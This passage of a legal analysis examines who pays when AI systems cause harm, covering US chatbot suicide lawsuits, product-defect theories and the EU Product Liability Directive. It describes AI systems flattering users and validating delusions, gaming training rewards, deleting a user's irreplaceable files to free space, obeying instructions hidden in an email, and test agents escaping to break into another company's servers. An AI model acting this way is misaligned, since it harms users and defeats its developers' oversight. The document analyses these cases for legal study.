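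Arbel and colleagues would eventually make A-corps compulsory for AI agents that act in public, partly because pedestrians and neighbours cannot choose which agent injures them. They would start with limited liability for owners, which brings back the problem of the $1 million fund. They reply that courts could still hold owners liable if they gave the A-corp too little capital, and that anyone who negligently created a harmful system would remain liable. They are also willing to drop the limit if it turns out to protect owners too much.

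But an A-corp's owner does not have to be its developer. In the paper's examples, an A-corp often works as somebody's personal assistant. If the aunt used the trust's money to set one up to manage the investments, the children would own it through the trust. A stranger hurt by its trading could collect from its assets, but the children could not recover their $600,000 loss by suing it, because those assets would already be theirs. They would again have to prove that the aunt or the developer had been careless.

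## The lawsuits over chatbots and users' deaths: product liability in the United States

Unlike the grandchildren whose trust lost money, a person injured by a defective product does not always have to prove that somebody was careless. If a bottle of lemonade explodes because of a flaw in the glass, the manufacturer must pay for the injury even if it ran an excellent factory. Families who blame chatbots for a relative's death are asking American courts to treat the chatbot as a defective product too.

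### A mother's case in Florida

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character A.I., an app in which people talk to chatbots that play characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he became addicted to it, withdrew from ordinary life and believed that the characters were real. He died by suicide in February 2024. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked on a similar chatbot.

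In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the rest of the case continue. The defendants had asked her to dismiss the case before any evidence came in, so she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true.

Character Technologies argued that it provided a service, to which strict product liability does not apply. Courts also generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products. In 2002, a federal court in Connecticut rejected a product liability claim by a mother who alleged that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. But in 2022, a Florida court held that Lyft's app was a product, in a suit by someone hit by a Lyft driver whom the app had allegedly distracted. Conway likewise treated Character A.I. as a product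 so far as Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but not so far as they concerned ideas expressed in it.

That distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot than to Lyft's app, because the alleged harm came from the conversations themselves. Conway reasoned that those conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. That reasoning could apply to almost anything a chatbot writes, so the exception for ideas may exclude very little.

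The defendants also relied on the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Conway accepted that they could assert their users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared at that stage to hold that a language model's output is speech. She cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's doubt about whether a person makes an expressive choice when a company leaves the decision to an AI tool. This doubt is greatest when the AI system pursues an aim its developer did not intend, since nobody at the company chose the message. However, the users' right to receive the words might not depend on who chose them.

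Conway also let the claims against Google proceed. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) explains that, under one theory, Google had supplied a defective component. A developer that supplies a general-purpose model for another company's app could face the same claim.

*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warned that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope. The parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, on largely undisclosed terms, so the warning was never tested and no jury decided whether the app was defective.

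### The ChatGPT cases in San Francisco

In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful death lawsuits against OpenAI (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). Coordination puts cases from several counties before one judge, but each family keeps its own claim. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI rushed it to market without adequately testing the effects of its "sycophantic design" (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026).

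Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers in August, MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported. There were 33 coordinated lawsuits by 1 December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

Some claims concern people who were not using the chatbot. In one case, a man killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Fortune (2025) reported that her estate had sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT validated his paranoid delusions about her. In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause a parallel lawsuit over a mother's killing and her son's suicide, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

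OpenAI's court filings describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service". California's trial courts have been receptive to social media companies' argument that they provide services rather than products. One court held in 2023 that Facebook was more like a service than a product. Another held the same year that social media platforms were not products, though it let negligence claims proceed. A federal judge in California instead examined the platforms feature by feature and allowed some product liability claims. None of these rulings binds Schulman. The European Union has settled the question with legislation that treats software as a product.

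ChatGPT is arguably closer to a product than Facebook, because OpenAI's own model generates the text, while Facebook mostly passes on what its users write. That difference should also weaken any defence under Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from claims over content provided by others. If Schulman decides that ChatGPT is a service, the families could still sue for negligence, but they would lose the claims that do not require proof of carelessness.

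### An update that flattered users

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek human approval at the expense of good answers. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as pursuing that approval "single-mindedly". In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

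OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once. For this update, it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions "in ways that were not intended".

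OpenAI's standard tests looked good before the launch, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the tests required before launch measured it. OpenAI went with the users' reaction over the testers' doubts and completed the release on 25 April. It began withdrawing the update three days later and has called the launch "the wrong call". In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

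This is an unintended aim of the goal misspecification kind. OpenAI wanted good answers and partly rewarded popular ones.

The episode gives the families much better evidence of what OpenAI knew than of a fault in other versions of GPT-4o. Staff had discussed the risk before the update, and the company described it publicly afterwards. But the update was in use for only a few days, while many of the lawsuits concern months of conversation with GPT-4o. OpenAI's account does not prove that earlier or later versions had the same fault to the same degree.

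### Accident or business plan

Most of the plaintiffs allege knowing or deliberate wrongdoing. Fortune (2025) reported that seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 accuse OpenAI of knowingly releasing GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. The parents of Zane Shamblin, who died at 23, filed one of them. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), they allege that OpenAI deliberately encouraged suicide by designing ChatGPT to stay engaged with suicidal users instead of ending the conversation.

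Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety. The states also present the models' flattery and imitation of emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. Iowa added a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

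| Allegation | Did the developer want the behaviour? | Claims it supports best |
|---|---|---|
| Character Technologies gave its chatbots human mannerisms | Yes | Design defect |
| OpenAI used flattery to keep people using ChatGPT | Yes, if the allegation is true | Design defect, unfair business practices |
| OpenAI released GPT-4o despite warnings about flattery | Perhaps not, but it accepted the risk | Negligence, design defect, failure to warn |
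| The April update validated users' anger and doubts | No, by OpenAI's account | Negligence, design defect and possibly manufacturing defect |

If OpenAI wanted the flattery, the model pursued the aim its developer intended, to the detriment of its users. The truth may lie between the two accounts, because a company can reward a model for winning users' approval in order to keep them as customers, without wanting to confirm anybody's delusions. Internal documents would be the best evidence of what OpenAI intended. The families do not have to choose between the accounts yet, because American courts let plaintiffs argue alternative theories that contradict each other. But OpenAI's intent could greatly affect the damages. Rinkerman notes that courts have awarded punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, against companies that knew of a danger and did not warn about it.

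### Design defects and warnings

A product has a design defect if it matches the manufacturer's plans but those plans are unsafe. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California's Supreme Court gave claimants two ways to prove such a defect.

Under the consumer expectations test, a product's design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The California Supreme Court held in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) that this test is suitable only when jurors can rely on everyday experience. Jurors can conclude without an engineer's help that a chatbot should not encourage a teenager's suicide, but they might well need that help to decide how reliably it should recognise veiled hints in a conversation that lasts for months.

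Under the risk-utility test, a claimant in California only has to show that the design caused the harm. The manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider the severity and likelihood of the harm, and the feasibility, cost and disadvantages of a safer design. Many other states put the burden on the claimant, who must prove that there was a reasonable alternative design. Ramakrishnan observes that the risk-utility test is close to negligence in substance, even though it is part of "strict" liability.

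OpenAI would have difficulty defending the April update under this test. The previous version was a safer alternative, and the company went back to it within days. California's rule against using later improvements to prove carelessness would not keep the withdrawal out of evidence, because the state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the rule does not apply to strict product liability.

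GPT-4o as a whole is harder to challenge. A supportive manner has benefits, and OpenAI points out that no single default personality could suit the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week. The Shamblins therefore name specific safeguards they consider feasible, such as ending conversations about self-harm and connecting the user to human help.

People at OpenAI chose the reward signals, the model's standing instructions and the safeguards around it, and a jury can assess those choices without knowing how the model selects each word. *National Law Review* raises the possibility that generative models do not fit design-defect law, because no programmer wrote the particular output that did the harm. It also quotes Dario Amodei's statement that developers do not know precisely why a model makes the choices it does. This would be a serious obstacle if claimants had to find the faulty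 line of code.

A product can also be defective because it lacks an adequate warning. In California, manufacturers must warn only of risks that they knew about or could have discovered with the best scientific knowledge of the time. A developer therefore has no duty to warn of an aim in its AI system that nobody could have detected. Sycophancy, however, was a known risk, at least after OpenAI published about it.

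The claimant must also show that a warning would have made a difference. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers, and Conway accepted this as enough for now. Some courts go further and presume that people would have heeded a warning. That presumption is reasonable for a parent, but much less so for an adult who already trusts the chatbot more than other people.

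The parties will dispute causation in many of these cases. OpenAI has responded to the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, by alleging that he had a pre-existing mental illness. Ramakrishnan expects the evidence to be unclear in many cases, but notes that judges often require less proof of causation when the proof of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it. Evidence that OpenAI had ignored warnings about flattery could therefore help a family prove causation as well as fault.

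### A departure from the design, or the design at work?

A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, even if the manufacturer was careful. If a factory makes 100,000 bottles and ten come out with thin glass, the manufacturer is liable for injuries from those ten even if no inspection could have found the flaw. An unintended aim in an AI model might therefore always be a manufacturing defect, depending on what counts as the model's design.

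Claimants could argue that a model's design is the behaviour its developer intended. OpenAI has acknowledged that its published Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Under California's standard jury instruction, jurors decide whether the product differs from the manufacturer's "design or specifications", or from other typical units of the same product. The April update seems to meet the first part of that test.

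Identical products can all have a manufacturing defect. If a worker sets the furnace to the wrong temperature and a whole batch of bottles comes out brittle, every bottle in the batch has one. OpenAI could object that nobody received a faulty copy because every user received the same model, but that objection is not decisive.

Ramakrishnan's account of training gives claimants another argument, though he uses it for a different purpose. He writes that a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are "discovered rather than designed", because an automated process finds them by trial and error. If nobody designed the weights, perhaps the only design is the developer's description of the behaviour it wanted. Training would then be the manufacturing process, and in April 2025 it produced a model that did not match that description.

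OpenAI's best answer is that the design is the training recipe, meaning the data, the reward signals and the importance given to each. OpenAI chose to reward thumbs-up ratings, the training ran as instructed, and the company released the model it had tested. In the bottle factory, the equivalent would be a furnace running at exactly the temperature the engineers had set, even though they had chosen the wrong temperature.

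On this view, a manufacturer's intended result cannot include everything it hoped for. Carmakers do not want their cars to roll over, but if a car rolls over because engineers made it too tall, the defect is in the design. If the intended result included such hopes, nearly every design defect would also be a manufacturing defect, since manufacturers rarely want their products to injure people. In the *Coordinated Latex Glove Litigation* (2002), a California appeals court explained that a manufacturing claim assumes that the design is suitable and that the manufacturing process deviated from it. A practical concern is that if the Model Spec defined the product, a developer could reduce its liability by publishing a vaguer one.

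The recipe view seems to fit the April update better, because the fault lay in what OpenAI chose to reward. But unintended aims have several causes, and a court does not have to classify them all the same way.

| How the aim arose | Example | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody carried out the training wrongly | A programmer accidentally reverses a reward, so training favours the worst answers | Manufacturing defect |
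| The objective left something out | The developer rewards approval in place of good advice | Design defect |
| The system found an overlooked way to earn reward | The boat circles for points and never finishes the race | Design defect |
| The objective was sound but the system learned a different goal | The agent goes to the coin's old place after researchers move the coin | Uncertain |

The coin example is the hardest to classify. The reward contained no mistake, which is a reason to call the result a departure from the design. But the developer chose a training environment in which the coin never moved, and that choice could be part of the design. If it is, the claimant faces the same difficulty as in negligence, which is to show what training would have taught the right goal.

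Product law offers such a claimant some help. Many courts let the jury infer a defect, without deciding which kind, when a product fails in a way that ordinarily results from one. This inference resembles Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine for negligence and has the same weakness when misbehaviour is common across the industry.

The classification matters because a claimant alleging a manufacturing defect would have to prove only that the model departed from its design and that the departure caused the harm. OpenAI could not defend itself by showing that it had tested thoroughly, that no safer model was feasible or that the model did far more good than harm.

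Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, contrary to its developer's written rules, in one conversation in ten million. With 500 million conversations a week, it would give 50 dangerous answers a week. If each was a manufacturing defect, the developer would have to pay for every resulting injury, even if nobody could have reduced the number. Under the risk-utility test, a jury would weigh the 50 answers against the value of all the other conversations, and the developer might owe nothing. Courts may hesitate to adopt the manufacturing theory for this reason. But bottle manufacturers have long paid for injuries caused by rare flaws that no inspection could catch, and they include the cost in the price.

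Under the manufacturing defect theory, a developer is worse off the further its model strays from what the developer wanted. The purpose test for employees has the opposite effect, since it favors a developer whose system's aim had nothing to do with the job. So if OpenAI stresses that nobody wanted the flattery, it supports the claim that the product departed from its design. OpenAI could answer that the model behaved as its training had shaped it, but that would invite the jury to find the design itself at fault.

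This choice matters less for families in California, where OpenAI would bear the burden of justifying the design anyway. But it could decide the case in a state that requires the claimant to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.

### Models that nobody sold and people who never used them

Ramakrishnan is sceptical of product liability for AI even if courts accept that models are products. One reason is that product liability requires a sale or distribution, so a product claim over the July attack on Hugging Face would fail. In another of his examples, closer to the chatbot cases, a developer keeps a model to itself and uses it as a sales agent on message boards, where it validates a stranger's delusions about his brother, and the stranger attacks the brother. The brother can sue only in negligence, though he could bring a product claim if the developer had sold the same model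 as a chatbot.

It is less clear whether product liability covers open release, in which a developer lets anyone download a model. A court might call the release commercial distribution if the developer does it to promote its business, but product liability almost certainly does not apply if the developer has no commercial motive. Courts could extend it to noncommercial releases, but the law normally makes everyone in the chain of distribution liable, from manufacturer to retailer. A hobbyist who put the downloaded model into a free app might then be liable for a defect that only the developer could have prevented.

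Another objection is that product liability law focuses on the finished product, while the mistake may lie in how the developer tested or supervised it. Suppose OpenAI employed people to review worrying conversations, and a reviewer overlooked an obvious emergency. No change to the model's design would have corrected the reviewer's mistake. A negligence claim can cover the model, the tests and the reviewers together. A claimant can often sue on both grounds, but Ramakrishnan worries that the product claim will distort the negligence claim. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court held that a jury could not find the company negligent in designing a car whose design was not defective.

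He also argues that the law's focus on consumers serves bystanders badly. Victims of the Oklahoma City bombing sued the manufacturer of the fertiliser used in the bomb. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1998, partly because the victims could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. Adams's estate could face a similar argument, because her son was the consumer, and a person with paranoid delusions may expect and want a chatbot to agree with him.

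This objection is weaker in California. The state's Supreme Court extended strict liability to bystanders in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), reasoning that they deserve at least as much protection as buyers because bystanders cannot inspect the product. Adams's estate can also use the risk-utility test, which counts the danger to everyone.

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor and probably the most prominent defender of product liability for AI, answers the objection about process. She argues that a developer's choices in cleaning data and testing models can themselves be evidence of a defect. Ramakrishnan accepts this but thinks the framework will sometimes distort the importance of those choices.

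The broader reply is that developers are best placed to prevent the harm. In *Loomis v. Amazon* (2021), a California appeals court listed the main reasons for strict product liability: the defendant may be able to make the product safer, may be the only company the injured person can sue, and can spread the cost of compensation. All three usually apply to a chatbot's developer. Only the developer can change the chatbot's training, and it sees test results that users don't.

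These reasons apply even more strongly to a model that never leaves the company, since no customer shares control of it. They support making developers pay for internal accidents, but they do not explain why a court should use the law of sales. A developer's ability to prevent harm is also a reason to hold it liable in negligence. Strict liability adds most to negligence when the developer could have done better in ways that an outsider cannot prove.

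Ramakrishnan is open to a narrow form of strict liability for extreme behaviour that strongly suggests carelessness, such as a model actively validating a user's clearly psychotic delusions. If Adams's estate proved its allegations, such a rule would probably cover her death, and the court would not have to decide whether training a model is more like designing a product or manufacturing one.

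## The European Union's Product Liability Directive

Suppose in 2027 a father in Munich asks an AI assistant to remove duplicate photographs from the family laptop. The developer trained the assistant partly by rewarding it for freeing disk space. The assistant deletes the duplicates and then 20,000 photographs that exist nowhere else. It then empties the recycle bin, which frees more space. A data recovery firm charges the father €1,500 and recovers half of the photographs.

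An American court might first have to decide whether the assistant was a product and what kind of defect it had. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) avoids most of that argument. It replaces a directive from 1985 and makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, including software, even if they were careful. The father would have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two.

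### When the rules take effect

Member states must write the directive into their national law by 9 December 2026. The new rules cover products that a business first supplies or uses in the EU on or after that date, and the 1985 rules still cover older products.

Member states' progress in transposing the directive has been uneven. CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* reported the first national adoption at the start of 2026. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed Germany, Finland, Czechia, Slovakia and Lithuania among the states that had published draft bills by June. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, a survey from around the summer, found that Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia and France were still preparing, and that there was no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

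People generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their country has implemented it, so a claimant can lose a case because the state was late. In *Faccini Dori v Recreb* (1994), a woman at Milan's railway station signed up for an English course, then tried to cancel under a consumer directive that Italy had not yet implemented. The European Court of Justice held that she could not use the directive against the company, though she might claim compensation from Italy.

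### Who pays, and for which losses

Under the directive, the manufacturer is whoever develops a product or sells it under their own name. If a phone company sells the assistant under its own brand but runs it on another company's model, the father can sue both. The model is then a component, and its developer is liable if the model made the assistant defective. The developer could avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the phone company's design, such as a standing instruction to free as much space as possible. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the father can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. None of them can use a contract to limit what they owe him, although software suppliers often do this with business customers.

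The directive's recitals, which explain how courts should read its articles, treat software as a product whether it runs on a device or reaches the user as an online service. OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as "a software-based service" would therefore not take ChatGPT outside the directive. The directive does not cover free and open-source software unless somebody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software.

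Information is not a product either, which could matter for chatbots. In *VI v Krone-Verlag* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had printed advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the correct time was two to five minutes. The European Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's developer might cite that case after a harmful answer, although a chatbot produces its advice rather than only carrying it as a newspaper does. The argument would do little for the developer of the Munich assistant, which deleted files itself.

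Only human beings can claim for their own losses, and Article 6 limits the kinds of loss.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Death, injury or medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| A damaged laptop that serves both home and work | Yes |
| A damaged server that serves only a business | No |
| Deleted family photographs | Yes |
| Deleted photographs that also serve a business | No |
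| Money lost on a bad investment | No |
| A private file that a stranger copies | No |

The father can recover the €1,500 because the loss includes the cost of restoring data. He may get nothing for the permanently lost pictures, because they had hardly any market value and compensation for distress depends on national law. *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (Faegre Drinker, 2026) found that the draft national bills already differ.

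The grandchildren whose trust fund shrank would have no claim under the directive, because it does not cover purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes, and the directive would not cover those losses either.

### What makes a system defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person has a right to expect or that the law requires. The same test covers faults in design, manufacture and warnings, so a European court need not decide whether training a model is more like designing a product or making one. The court considers what the public at large may expect in any reasonably foreseeable use. If an AI assistant is dangerous, telling users that it can make mistakes would not make it safe.

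Article 7 also requires courts to consider how a product's ability to learn after sale affects its safety. Under recital 32, the maker of a product whose design lets it "develop unexpected behaviour" still has to pay for any harm that results. This comes close to making developers liable for unintended aims as such. But recitals only guide interpretation, and the quoted sentence ends a passage about learning after sale. It may therefore not cover the Munich assistant, which acquired its preference for free space during training, before anyone bought it.

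The father would therefore rely on the general test. He has a good case, because people who ask a system to delete duplicates have a right to expect it to keep the originals.

Poor security can also make a product defective. Suppose the assistant had wiped the laptop because it followed instructions a criminal hid in an email. If obeying such instructions made the assistant defective, the criminal's involvement would not reduce what the developer owed the father. The UK taskforce expects English law to be considerably more favourable to developers when a bad actor misuses a system.

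### Disclosure and presumptions

Claimants in much of continental Europe have less access to an opponent's documents than claimants in American courts. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The father might request the assistant's logs, the developer's test results and its records of what the training rewarded. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. But it can also make the developer compile existing information into a new document that a judge can understand.

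Article 10 then lets the claimant prove some facts indirectly.

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose evidence it had to disclose | A defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | A defect |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation |
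| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. The father could argue that deleting the originals was an equally obvious malfunction. This presumption resembles Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, but it establishes a defect rather than carelessness, so the developer could not rebut it by showing that it tested thoroughly.

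The last presumption may be the most useful in AI cases. The recitals name machine learning as a possible source of excessive difficulty, and the claimant does not have to explain how the system works or why that makes proof hard. German judges normally have to be convinced of a fact, with little room for doubt. If an expert persuaded the judge that a defect was 60% probable, the father would ordinarily lose. But if the judge accepted that full proof was excessively difficult, 60% could be enough, and the developer would have to rebut the presumption. The presumption's usefulness depends largely on how national courts interpret "excessive" and "likely".

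### Defects that nobody could discover

Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Courts look at the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so the manufacturer's own ignorance is irrelevant.

The word "accessible" comes from a dispute over the 1985 directive, *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997). The court's adviser, Giuseppe Tesauro, contrasted an American researcher who publishes in an international English-language journal with one in Manchuria whose work appears only in a local journal in Chinese. He reasoned that a European manufacturer could hardly be expected to find the second researcher's work. Research on unintended aims is very accessible by this standard, because AI companies publish much of it themselves, in English and on the internet.

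A developer that has published such research therefore cannot claim that the general danger was unknown, but it can still argue that Article 11 concerns the defect in the particular product at issue. A paper showing that models learn to earn rewards in unwanted ways does not reveal that a particular assistant will empty a recycle bin.

National courts have disagreed on a similar question. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused the defence to a bottler after a mineral water bottle exploded and injured a child, because the industry knew that bottles could have hairline cracks, even if no inspection caught every one. But in 1999 an Amsterdam court allowed the defence for HIV-infected blood because no test could then have detected the virus in that donation, even though doctors knew of the danger.

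Under the German approach, the defence would probably fail for almost any unintended aim, since the industry knows that training can produce them. Under the Dutch approach, the outcome would depend on whether a test existed that could have exposed the fault. The Munich developer would probably lose under the Dutch approach too, because it could have given the assistant a folder of duplicates and originals and checked what was left, much as *BAITBENCH* plants shortcuts to see whether agents take them. The defence is more plausible for an aim that appears only in rare conditions that no known test reproduces.

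Keeping research secret would not help a developer much. If a competitor or a university publishes the same finding, the knowledge becomes accessible to everyone. A court would also be unlikely to treat a defect as undiscoverable if the developer's own staff had discovered it. Under negligence law, however, a developer can sometimes benefit from having investigated its system less carefully.

Member states may also exclude the defence. Article 18 lets them keep existing laws that do so, such as those Finland and Luxembourg had under the 1985 directive, or exclude it for specific products on public-interest grounds. A developer might therefore be liable in Finland for a defect that the defence would excuse in another member state.

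### Control through updates

A carmaker can avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after it sold the car. AI developers will rarely be able to use this defence. A manufacturer keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply updates, and it remains liable for later defects caused by software within its control. If an AI assistant behaved well until an update trained it to maximise free storage space, the developer would still be liable for the resulting damage.

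The same applies when the product becomes unsafe because the developer did not supply a necessary update. The directive does not require anyone to issue updates, but a developer that could have fixed the problem and did not may have to pay for the harm. If the father negligently ignored an update that would have saved the pictures, he could lose some or all of his compensation.

If the developer keeps control of the assistant after release, courts also consider whether the fault became discoverable during that period. Suppose the developer released the assistant in January, researchers published a test in June that exposed the fault, and the assistant deleted the photographs in September. The developer might have had the defence in March, but by September it had had three months to learn of the fault and correct it.

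A developer has less control over a model if people can download it and the developer cannot alter their copies. It can still use the defence if a user's retraining created the unintended aim, and a business that substantially changes the model and supplies it to others counts as the manufacturer of the new version. But if the aim was already in a commercially released model, giving up control does not remove the original developer's liability.

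An update that amounts to a "substantial modification" can bring an older product under the new rules. Where product safety law sets no other threshold, an update is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the danger. A chatbot launched in 2024 might therefore come under the new rules if its developer replaces its model in 2027. The developer could respond that it had always planned to replace the model, and the possibility of that defence gives companies a reason to write very broad risk assessments.

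### Test agents that break into a company

Suppose that in 2027 an American developer's agents escape from an internal test and break into the servers of a software company in Lyon, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. They alter some code and copy files. The company spends €400,000 on repairs.

The Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product for its own use, and agents that break into strangers' computers do not provide the safety the public has a right to expect. These points support the claim, but a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Placing a product on the market means supplying it in the EU for distribution, consumption or use, and the developer did not supply its test model to anyone.

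A product is put into service when it is first used in the EU, in the course of a commercial activity, without having been sold. If the developer ran the test in California, the model was not used in the EU, even though the damage occurred there. If the test ran on servers in Ireland, the company in Lyon can argue that the developer put the model into service. In *Veedfald v Århus Amtskommune* (2001), a Danish hospital ruined a donated kidney by flushing it with a defective fluid made by another hospital in the same county. The European Court of Justice allowed a claim under the 1985 directive although nobody had sold the fluid. But the hospital used the fluid to treat a patient, whereas a developer can say that it tests a model to decide whether to put it into service.

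In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the legal researcher Gianmarco Gori raises another possible defence, that the manufacturer did not want the product to leave its control. Gori asks whether "I didn't want this to happen" should be enough, or whether someone should examine what the company did to prevent it. The directive's recitals describe a narrower case, in which another person causes the product to leave the manufacturing process. This fits the theft of a model better than agents escaping by themselves, because the law does not treat the agents as persons.

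Even if the company overcame all this, its claim would fail because the directive compensates only human beings and doesn't cover servers or data used only for business. PocketOS could not recover for its deleted database for the same reasons, even though Cursor had sold it the coding agent. An individual customer whose private files the agents copied would also fail, since the directive covers the destruction of data but not leaks. That customer might have a separate claim under data protection law.

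### What national law has to do

The directive leaves claims under national fault law intact, so the company in Lyon could sue the developer for carelessness. EU rules generally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred, which here is France. Article 1240 of the French Civil Code requires anyone whose fault causes damage to compensate for it, and it makes no general exception for purely financial loss. The company would have to prove that the developer was at fault and that this fault caused its €400,000 loss.

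A company in Munich would find it harder to recover its losses from the same attack, and could receive much less. Section 823 of the German Civil Code protects listed interests such as health and property, but not wealth in general. Some German courts have treated the deletion of data as damage to the disk that held it. That reasoning might cover the altered code, but perhaps not the cost of investigating copied files.

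Neither company could rely on the directive's presumptions, which apply only to claims under it, and both would depend on national procedure to obtain the developer's records. Even Herbosch, who defends existing tort law, concedes in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025) that without a presumption of causation or something like it, victims will bear the burden.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

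In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault claims over AI easier to prove while leaving each country's definition of fault in place. According to the European Parliament's publication *AI liability directive*, courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, which EU law defines mainly by their use. A defendant that refused would have been presumed to have breached its duty of care.

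The proposal's other main tool was a presumption of causation. Cristina Frattone explains in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) that a claimant who had proved the other elements of the claim could have asked the court to presume the causal link. For systems outside the high-risk class, the presumption would have applied only where proving the link was excessively difficult. If the company in Lyon had shown that the developer carelessly rewarded cheating in training, the developer would have had to disprove the connection with the attack. The presumption would have added little to a claim about poor containment.

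The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". It confirmed the decision in July, and the formal notice appeared in October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). The February announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance had criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Kroet's *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* (2025) reports that the German Socialist MEP Tiemo Wölken suspected a connection and sued the Commission for documents. Frattone thinks American pressure may have played a part but that the proposal was already in trouble. In October 2026 Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed "big reluctance" among national governments, according to Soares's *European Parliament Divided on How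 to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (2026).

Supporters of the withdrawal considered the proposal unnecessary. Parliament's consumer protection committee called it premature because the EU had only recently adopted the AI Act, its main AI safety law, and the new product directive. ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* reported that some in the industry hoped dropping it would "clean up the patchwork" of AI rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, argued that member states would have applied it "in different ways". This criticism is fair, since the directive left fault undefined, but without it the states' rules differ at least as much. Her argument better supports a regulation, which applies directly in every member state.

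Axel Voss, the parliamentarian responsible for the proposal, accused the Commission of choosing a "Wild West approach" that benefits only large technology companies, Wiggin reports. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, objects that fines under that Act punish a company without compensating anyone. Frattone expects the withdrawal to hurt victims more than businesses, because companies would have needed lawyers in each country either way. She also criticises the proposal's vague thresholds. A July 2025 study for the Parliament found both directives inadequate and called for strict liability for high-risk systems, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*.

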